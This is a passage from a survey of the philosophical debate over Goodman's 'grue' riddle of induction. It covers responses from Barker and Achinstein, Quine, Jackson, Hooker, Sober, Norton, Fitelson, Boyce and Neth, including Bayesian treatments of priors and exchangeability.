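Most early critics looked for a difference between "green" and "grue" that does not depend on the history of the words' use. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein tried in 1960 to defend the idea that "grue" refers to a time in a way that "green" does not, despite Goodman's argument that each word can be defined from the other pair. They used a different definition, on which a thing is grue *at a moment* if it is green then and the moment is before *t*, or blue then and the moment is *t* or later.

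If a jeweller examines an always-green emerald in 2020, and *t* is again the start of 2036, the emerald is always grue under Goodman's definition. Under the time-shift definition, it is grue in 2020 and bleen in 2040, and it would have to turn blue in 2036 to stay grue. The time-shift definition also does not depend on whether anyone has examined the emerald, so if all emeralds are always grue in this sense, every emerald in existence changes colour at *t*.

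Goodman complained that readers mixed up the two definitions, and in 1973 he listed common mistakes about the riddle. A reply that stones do not suddenly change colour counts against the time-shift hypothesis, but Goodman's hypothesis involves no such change. Many later writers, including Dorst, have nevertheless preferred the time-shift version because it is simpler to handle.

Barker and Achinstein's own argument was that a painter can represent a green thing with green paint whatever the date, but that even someone who had grown up speaking of grue and bleen would need green paint to represent a grue thing for times before *t* and blue paint for times after. On this view, a predicate makes no hidden reference to a date if a single picture can represent all its instances.

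Goodman replied the same year that a picture can represent a thing without sharing its colour. A painter could use black and white cross-hatching as the sign for grue, and the same picture would then represent a grue thing at any date. Barker and Achinstein could object that people do not normally paint colours this way, but they would then be relying on custom, which Goodman considered an appeal to entrenchment "in a more roundabout and covert way".

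Dorst thinks this was Goodman's real case against every rival criterion, although Goodman did not state it in the lectures. Any criterion has to be put into words or pictures, someone can interpret those in an unusual way, and only custom excludes the unusual interpretation. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a criterion may need established words to express it and still describe something other than the history of words. A doctor who defines fever by a thermometer reading relies on the customary meaning of "thermometer", yet fever is not a matter of custom. Dorst himself concedes that the argument may go too far in the extreme case of a bare list of all the projectible predicates.

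### Pointing, similarity and kinds

Wesley Salmon thought induction should start with predicates people can teach by pointing. To teach "green", a parent can show a child leaves and limes, contrast them with tomatoes, and let the child notice what the leaves and limes have in common. "Grue" does not seem teachable in this way, because nobody can tell by looking at a stone when it was first examined.

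But anyone pointing at green things before *t* is also pointing at grue things, so the samples do not determine which class the child should learn. Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised this problem about teaching by pointing in general. Salmon could say that the child will pick up the visible resemblance among the samples. This is surely true of actual children, but the explanation then rests on resemblance, which pointing only makes use of.

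In his essay "Natural Kinds", published at the end of the 1960s, W. V. Quine suggested that projectible predicates are those that apply to kinds, and that people sort things into kinds by an inborn sense of similarity. Two green emeralds strike us as more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. Quine applied the same idea to Hempel's raven paradox. Hempel had accepted that a green leaf supports the law that all ravens are black. Quine disagreed, because he thought that ravens and black things form kinds but things that are not black do not.

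Quine admitted that similarity is a doubtful notion for science because nobody could define it in more basic terms. One proposal defines a kind as a set whose members are more like one another than they all are like anything outside it. Goodman had shown how this fails with the set of all things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of the three features, so the set may pass the test, although nobody would call it a kind.

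Quine appealed to natural selection to explain why an inborn sense of similarity should be any guide to nature. Creatures whose groupings led to bad predictions tended to die early, so the groupings that survived are mostly useful ones. Goodman objected that up to *t* a creature that projected "grue" would have done just as well as one that projected "green", so selection could not have favoured either. He also thought that an inborn disposition could favour the green things only if some feature distinguished them from the grue ones, and that feature would then be the solution to the riddle.

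Goodman's point about selection is hard to answer if the question is whether we may trust our sense of similarity after *t*, because a difference that has not yet appeared cannot have affected past survival. The point is a weaker objection to Quine's psychological account. Eyes respond to light, not to the date when something is first examined, so selection for good colour vision could have produced creatures that group green things together even if favouring "green" over "grue" had never affected survival. Whether this counts as a solution again depends on what a solution is expected to do.

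### Emeralds that nobody had examined

Frank Jackson argued instead, in 1975, that nothing is wrong with the predicate "grue" and that the mistake lies in the inference. Suppose every lobster someone has seen was red, but all of them were cooked, and the person knows they would not have been red otherwise. It would be foolish for that person to conclude that live lobsters in the sea are red. Jackson generalized that observed Fs that are G do not support "all Fs are G" if all of them also had some further property H and we know that they would not have been G without it.

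In the emerald case, F is "emerald", G is "grue" and H is "examined before *t*". The stone the jeweller examined in 2020 is green. Had nobody examined it before *t*, it would still have been green, and therefore not grue. So the grue inference violates the condition, while the green inference satisfies it.

This reply explains what is odd about the grue evidence without a list of forbidden predicates, and why similar inferences go wrong with ordinary words such as "red". Its weak point is the knowledge it requires. Because we believe that looking at emeralds does not affect their colour, we say that the stone would still have been green. Someone who believed that all emeralds are grue could say instead that it would have been blue. According to Dorst, the usual theory of counterfactuals doesn't settle the matter. On that theory, we consider the possible situations in which nobody examined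 the stone before *t* and pick the one most similar to the actual situation. A speaker who grew up with "grue" may disagree with us about which one that is.

Goodman had a particular reason to be dissatisfied with this kind of answer. He had turned to induction because he could not explain which generalisations support counterfactuals, and Jackson's condition uses counterfactuals to explain which generalisations the evidence supports. Jackson could fairly reply that a condition may be correct even if applying it takes prior knowledge, but the condition would still not tell someone without that knowledge where to begin.

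The condition also depends on Goodman's own definition. On the time-shift definition, an emerald that is green in 2020 is grue in 2020 whether or not anyone examines it. Dorst finds no other property of the observed emeralds that could replace examination in the condition without assuming that the grue hypothesis is false.

### Did grue refute Hempel?

Hempel gave up hope of a purely formal definition of confirmation. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) he wrote that confirmation "cannot be adequately defined by syntactical means alone", and credited Goodman with making this clear. He adapted Goodman's example to his ravens. A thing is "blite" if it is examined before *t* and black, or not examined before *t* and white. Black ravens examined before *t* are formally instances of "all ravens are blite", but Hempel said that they do not support it, however many there are.

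In *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel* (1968), Hooker observed that critics wrote as if Goodman had derived a contradiction from Hempel's theory, but he could find no derivation in print. He worked through the basic case using Hempel's criterion, which assesses a hypothesis as if the individuals in the evidence were the only ones that existed. In this case, the evidence is that *a* is an emerald, was examined before *t* and is green.

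1. If *a* were the only thing, all emeralds would be green. The evidence confirms "all emeralds are green".
2. If *a* were the only thing, all emeralds would also be grue. The evidence confirms "all emeralds are grue".
3. An emerald not examined before *t* would have to be green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. Together, the hypotheses therefore entail that there is no such emerald, or in other words that every emerald was examined before *t*.
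4. If *a* were the only thing, this would be true as well. The evidence confirms it too.

Hooker writes "not green" where Goodman has "blue", but the result is the same because nothing is both green and blue. The three confirmed statements can all be true together. They become inconsistent only when we add the claim that some emerald was not examined before *t*. Everybody believes that claim, but Hempel's theory does not allow it as evidence, because evidence must describe named individuals and cannot be a bare claim that something of a certain sort exists.

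Naming an unexamined emerald *b* does not produce a contradiction either. If the evidence adds only that *b* is an emerald not examined before *t*, it no longer confirms either hypothesis, since it leaves the colour of *b* open. If it adds that *b* is green, it confirms the green hypothesis and disconfirms the grue one, but then the colour that was supposed to be predicted is already known.

Hooker checked ten combinations of evidence about one or two emeralds and found no contradiction. He did not regard this as a proof, but he thought it put the burden on anyone who still alleged a contradiction. Hempel's earlier theorem, that consistent evidence confirms only statements that can be true together, gives a more general reason to expect this result. Hooker also accused Hempel of the same mistake that Hempel had diagnosed in the raven paradox. Hempel thought it obvious that black ravens count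 against the claim that all ravens not examined before *t* are white. On his own criterion they confirm it, and he was relying on the unstated belief that there are ravens not examined before *t*.

The formal point is right and corrects a loose way of talking about the riddle, but, as Hooker went on to explain, it does not help Hempel much. The same evidence confirms that everything there is was examined before *t*, and with it any claim about things not examined before *t*. These claims never contradict one another, because they can all be true if there are no such things. If *t* is a few hours from now, the criterion provides no way to choose between hypotheses about tomorrow, so long as they use predicates like "grue" and the evidence includes the times of the observations. A logic of confirmation was supposed to take people rationally beyond their evidence, and Hooker thought this failure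 brought back the sceptical problem about induction "in a fairly acute form".

Hooker suggested that the problem might be a reason to treat predicates of time and place differently from ordinary ones like "black", since it does not arise if the evidence is stated without them. This is close to Carnap's 1947 proposal, but Hooker left the question open.

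## The debate since 1980 and the anthology Grue!

The problem Goodman raised for the logic of confirmation also arises for a child learning from experience. What the child has met so far fits many different generalisations, and something must make some of them better candidates than others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued, in a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, that this something must be in place before learning begins. The proceedings appeared in 1980 as *Language and Learning*.

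Faculty of Language (2014), a linguistics blog, explains Fodor's argument, which distinguishes acquiring a concept from coming to believe something by means of it. Fodor said that theories of learning explain only the second. They describe how experience raises or lowers confidence in hypotheses, so they presuppose a stock of hypotheses and of projectible predicates in which to state them. Nobody can acquire the concept of green by testing hypotheses about green things, because the tests already require the concept. Piaget held that children move from weaker systems of concepts to stronger ones by learning. Fodor thought this made no sense, although stronger concepts might still mature without being learned. He and Chomsky regarded the general point as close to a tautology, and thought the substantive task was to find out which hypotheses people are born able to consider.

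Fodor took Goodman's puzzle to show that learning needs an innate ordering of hypotheses. Hilary Putnam denied this in his foreword to the 1983 edition of Goodman's book. Entrenchment also ranks hypotheses before new evidence comes in, but the ranking comes from the history of a language and changes as people make new projections. Fodor could answer that people had to make the first projections without any such history. That seems right, and it means learners start with some bias. It does not follow that they are born with a ranking of "green" above "grue", or that experience can't alter their ranking.

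Putnam thought Goodman had instead proved that the validity of an induction is not a matter of its form. His example against Carnap uses only respectable scientific quantities. Suppose we know that a certain length lies between 0 and 1, and we want the probability that it is below 1/2. If length is a primitive term of the language and we spread probability evenly over its values, the answer is 0.5. If the primitive term is instead the square of the length, the same even spread gives 0.25, because a length below 1/2 has a square below 1/4. The logic is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of primitive term.

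In 1982 Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone has always meant addition by "plus", rather than an operation that gives the same results as addition for all the numbers the person has added so far but gives 5 for larger ones. Everything the person has said and done fits both interpretations, just as the emeralds examined before *t* fit both "green" and "grue".

### Stalker's anthology

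By the 1990s the literature was so large that John Earman joked that philosophers had spilled enough ink on the problem to drown an elephant. Stalker's *Grue! The New Riddle of Induction* (1994) collected fifteen essays. Eight were new and seven were reprints, three of them with new postscripts. The volume includes Quine's "Natural Kinds" and essays by the philosophers of science Elliott Sober and Brian Skyrms.

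The book's annotated bibliography covers 316 works and takes up 177 pages. Douglas Stalker, the editor, told Marshall in *Philosophical Debunking* that he compiled it by hand over many years, going through the university library one book or journal issue at a time. He counted about twenty approaches to the riddle, including ones that rely on entrenchment, natural kinds, simplicity, real properties, counterfactuals or probability. None has become the standard answer, and Stalker added that philosophers have not even fully agreed on what the problem is.

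He also noted that in recent years the counterfactual approach, which goes back to Jackson, has drawn the most attention. It still faces the objection that a defender of grue can assert rival counterfactuals. Warren (2021) distinguishes two readings of this objection and argues that both fail, for different reasons. Wolfgang Freitag has proposed a related solution, on which certain circumstances defeat the projection of "grue" but not that of "green". *Bet Accepted* (2018) disputes that this solves the riddle.

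### Priors and likelihoods

The probabilistic approach has the advantage of showing exactly where a difference between the two hypotheses could lie. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, uses the framework called Bayesianism, which measures the plausibility of a hypothesis by its probability. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

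P(H) is the *prior probability*, the probability of H before the evidence comes in. P(E given H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if H is true. The likelihood is easy to confuse with the posterior probability, which is the quantity on the left.

Let E be the statement that all the emeralds examined before *t* are green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail E, so both have a likelihood of 1, and learning E multiplies their priors by the same number, 1/P(E). Suppose someone gives all-green a prior of 0.2, all-grue a prior of 0.002, and E a probability of 0.25. Learning E then multiplies each prior by four, which gives 0.8 and 0.008. All-green is still a hundred times as probable as all-grue. Any advantage that all-green has after the update must already have been in the priors.

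On this account the evidence raises the probability of *both* hypotheses, whereas Goodman held that green emeralds give no support to the grue hypothesis. Sober measures support by the difference between posterior and prior, so all-green gains more (0.6 against 0.006) if it has the higher prior. He says that his main conclusions do not depend on this measure, but the conclusion that all-green gains more does. If we divide the posterior by the prior instead, both hypotheses receive the same support, whatever their priors.

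Sober does not think reason alone can supply the priors. An objective prior would require a chance process that gave emeralds their colours, like drawing slips of paper from an urn, but the laws of nature did not come from such a process. A subjective prior only describes how confident someone happens to be. He thinks we favour the hypothesis that all emeralds are green because we hold theories about the world, for example that emeralds share a microstructure and that microstructure determines colour.

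He then separates the general hypothesis from the prediction about the next stone. In his example, an urn holds a thousand balls taken at random from a source that is half red and half green. If the first 250 balls drawn are green, it becomes more probable that all thousand are. But each ball's colour was settled independently, so the next one still has an even chance of being green. Sober, however, puts each ball back before the next draw. A later draw may then bring up a ball already seen, so after 250 green draws the chance of another is about 0.6. The example works as he intends if the balls are not put back.

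Sober concludes that Goodman was wrong to link the support for a generalisation to the support for its next instance. He also concludes that accidental generalisations can be confirmed, since it would be a fluke if all the balls were green. This criticism seems not to apply to Goodman, who did not count such support as confirmation. The 250 green balls make "all the balls are green" more probable only because fewer balls are left to check, and they give no support to the claim that the remaining balls are green.

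The example does show what carrying over requires. Let *p* be the probability of E and *q* the initial probability that the next emerald will be green. Let *c* be the amount by which the probability of both together exceeds *p* × *q*. Then the probability that the next emerald is green, given E, is

*q* + *c*/*p*.

E supports the prediction only if *c* is greater than zero, that is, if past and future emeralds tend to match in colour. Even then, green may not be the better bet. If *q* and *c*/*p* are both 1/5, the evidence doubles the probability of green, but only to 2/5.

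Neither the observations nor the rules of probability fix *c*. To fix it, we need an assumption about how emeralds get their colours. Sober's title comes from the scientist's rule that data mean nothing without a model. He rejects entrenchment for the same reason, since a record of how people have used a word describes only the past. He compares looking for a solution based on past experience and pure reason to asking which types of butter can cut a diamond. Skyrms is much more sympathetic to Goodman. He thinks a theory should explain how we base present judgements of projectibility on past judgements and on how past projections turned out, and he uses personal probabilities to make this idea precise.

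Goodman could grant that we need a model and ask how we arrived at it. The emeralds examined so far have all matched in colour, but they have also matched in what we might call "grulour", that is, in whether they are grue or bleen. The same observations therefore fit both "microstructure determines colour" and its rival, "microstructure determines grulour".

### Rewriting the whole of science

A defender of grue can continue in this way until every law of physics and chemistry has a grue-like counterpart. Norton (2003) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this defeats what is new in the riddle. Philosophers had long known that a pattern can continue in more than one way. On Norton's reading, Goodman added a general argument that no theory of induction can choose between the continuations, because the formula that defines "grue" from "green" and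 "blue" also defines "green" from "grue" and "bleen". Norton replies that the symmetry either fails or is perfect, and does no damage in either case.

In ordinary life, gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but they do not generally share the grue-like versions of those properties. A theory of induction can use such facts.

If someone removes the asymmetry by translating all of science, Norton thinks the two hypotheses no longer describe different worlds. He compares the translation to an overnight change in which all lengths and durations in the universe double and all masses halve. Light takes twice as long to arrive from the Sun, but clocks run at half speed, so nobody notices. The speed of light and Planck's constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, keep their numerical values, and apart from gravity every law of physics looks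 the same. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz, which is green, now reflects it at 275, which is infrared, but every instrument for measuring colour has changed to match. Norton concludes that we have described one world in two systems of units. Anyone who insists on a real difference must locate it in facts that science cannot express, and no theory of induction should have to detect those.

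The comparison works for a complete translation, in which "all emeralds are grue" means in the new language just what "all emeralds are green" means in ours. But Goodman's hypothesis uses "blue" in the ordinary sense, and anyone who digs up an emerald after *t* can see whether it is true. For that hypothesis, Norton has to rely on facts about gems, which he admits we know through further inductions in gemology and chemistry. All the gems behind those inductions were examined before *t*. Norton accepts this because he thinks that there is no universal theory of induction and that particular facts license particular inferences. He is also arguing against a bolder claim than Goodman made, since Goodman meant entrenchment to distinguish the predicates.

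### Logic, old evidence and ravens

In a 2008 paper on the riddle, Branden Fitelson compared Goodman's argument with a complaint about deductive logic. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement. Some critics find this absurd, because nobody who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs should go on to believe everything. But classical logic doesn't imply that anyone should. The complaint needs a further premise, for instance that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. A defender of classical logic can reject that premise, because someone who finds a contradiction would do better to give up one of the beliefs that produced it.

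Fitelson found a similar gap in the case of grue, between a logical relation of confirmation among statements and a particular person's having good evidence for a hypothesis. The usual way to connect the two is Carnap's rule that people should judge support relative to everything they know. Bayesians have a separate reason to be wary of that rule, called the problem of old evidence. If someone already knows E, then P(E) is 1, and by Bayes's theorem E does not change the probability of any hypothesis. Evidence would therefore stop supporting anything as soon as we knew it. Because of this problem, Goodman's argument cannot rely on Carnap's rule against Bayesians, although it seems to need it. The problem also leaves Bayesians without an agreed account of when green emeralds are evidence for anyone.

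In 2014 Boyce offered a different defense of Hempel's original theory, arguing that the grue and raven paradoxes are the same. A green emerald examined before *t* is an instance of "all green emeralds are examined before *t*", which is logically equivalent to "no emerald left unexamined until *t* is green". So by the reasoning by which green leaves confirm that all ravens are black, green emeralds examined before *t* confirm that those not examined until *t* are not green. This argument does not use the word "grue".

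Boyce also works in the other direction. Suppose someone who knows nothing about ravens has seen many birds, all brown and none of them ravens. A bird is "blaven" if it is a black raven or a brown bird of another kind. Every bird this person has seen is blaven, and if all birds are blaven, then ravens are black. With a second word for brown ravens and black birds of other kinds, a speaker could define "brown" and "black" in terms of the two new words. This reproduces Goodman's symmetry without mentioning a time.

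Hempel had said that the raven result looks odd because we usually know beforehand that a leaf is not a raven. Boyce applies this to emeralds. Someone who knows that a stone is being examined before *t* also knows that it cannot refute a claim about stones examined later, so its colour does not test that claim. A critic can avoid this objection by recording the stone simply as a "grue emerald", but the same method works with "blaven birds". Hempel might reject such reports altogether, arguing that people see that a stone is green but must infer from the date that it is grue.

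Boyce's parallel is convincing for theories like Hempel's, in which instances always confirm and equivalent statements share their evidence, though it may not help Hempel much. Counting a green leaf as evidence that ravens are black seemed harmless because the leaf had so little to do with ravens, but in the parallel case a survey of brown sparrows supports the same claim.

### Random emeralds

If only their priors distinguish all-green from all-grue, Bayesians need a reason to give all-grue a low one. Fitelson had raised the suspicion that they were merely writing a prejudice against grue into their formulas. Neth (2025), in *Random Emeralds*, forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, derives the low prior from two assumptions.

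The first assumption is random sampling, which means the emeralds are equally likely to turn up in any order. The second is that colour is independent of observation, so learning which emeralds are green gives us no information about when we will observe them. If an angel announced that one of the next two emeralds will be green and the other blue, then on these assumptions we would have no reason to expect the green one first. More generally, all sequences with the same number of green emeralds must have the same probability, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

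Suppose we will observe *n* emeralds, each green or blue, *k* of them before *t*. All-grue then requires one particular sequence, *k* green stones followed by *n* − *k* blue ones. If *n* is 10 and *k* is 5, there are 252 ways to arrange five green and five blue stones, and all 252 must be equally probable. The prior of all-grue therefore cannot exceed 1/252, and it reaches that limit only if we are certain that exactly five stones will be green. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If *k* stays at 5, the limit falls to 1/15,504 for twenty stones and to less than one in two million for fifty. All-green has no such limit, because there is only one way to arrange stones that are all green.

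The limit is much less severe if the change comes near the end. For Goodman's marbles, with ninety-nine draws up to VE day and one after, only a hundred sequences contain a single non-red marble, so the limit is 1/100. That is still enough to favour red. If every number of red marbles from 0 to 100 is equally likely beforehand, as on Carnap's measure, the wholly red sequence has a prior of 1/101. The sequence in which every marble satisfies Goodman's predicate S has a prior one hundredth as large. After ninety-nine red marbles, the odds are therefore a hundred to one that the next is red, which is again Carnap's figure of 100/101.

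Neth faces the same objection as Carnap, that a change of vocabulary seems to reverse the result. If we assume all orders of *grue* and *bleen* stones are equally probable, the argument limits all-green but not all-grue.

Neth replies that random sampling does not justify this second assumption. With two stones, a stone is grue if it is green and observed first or blue and observed second, and otherwise bleen. "Grue, then bleen" means that both stones are green, while "bleen, then grue" means that both are blue. The second assumption treats these two sequences as equally likely, so it requires us to think two green stones exactly as likely as two blue ones. But someone sampling at random may well think blue more likely, and give two blue stones a probability of 0.6 and two green ones 0.4. If this person learns that a stone is grue, the probability that it will be observed second rises from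 0.5 to 0.6, because the stone is probably blue and a blue stone is grue only if it comes second. Learning that the stone is green would have left that probability at 0.5. Being grue is therefore not independent of the order of observation, whichever pair of words the person grew up with.

The example assumes that colour is independent of the order of observation. A defender of grue can assume instead that being grue is independent of it, and the axioms of probability allow this. Neth accepts this but objects that the defender must then believe that, even in a random sample, a stone's colour carries information about when somebody will pick it up, which "almost seems like believing in magic". Someone can speak a language that contains "grue" without accepting this claim about stones.

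Neth's own assumptions describe the best case for induction, and real emeralds may not fit it, since miners do not draw at random from all the emeralds that anyone will ever see. If green stones tend to lie nearer the surface than blue ones, the early finds will be mostly green and the later ones may not be. Neth replies that in such a case nobody would find it puzzling to be unsure about the next stone, and that the riddle seemed so troubling because it appeared to arise even under ideal conditions.

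The independence of colour is harder to defend, because nothing observed before *t* can establish that it will hold afterwards. Neth leaves open what grounds our belief in it, and suggests that looking for objective grounds may be a mistake. Perhaps, he writes, believing that certain properties are independent of observation "is just how we roll".
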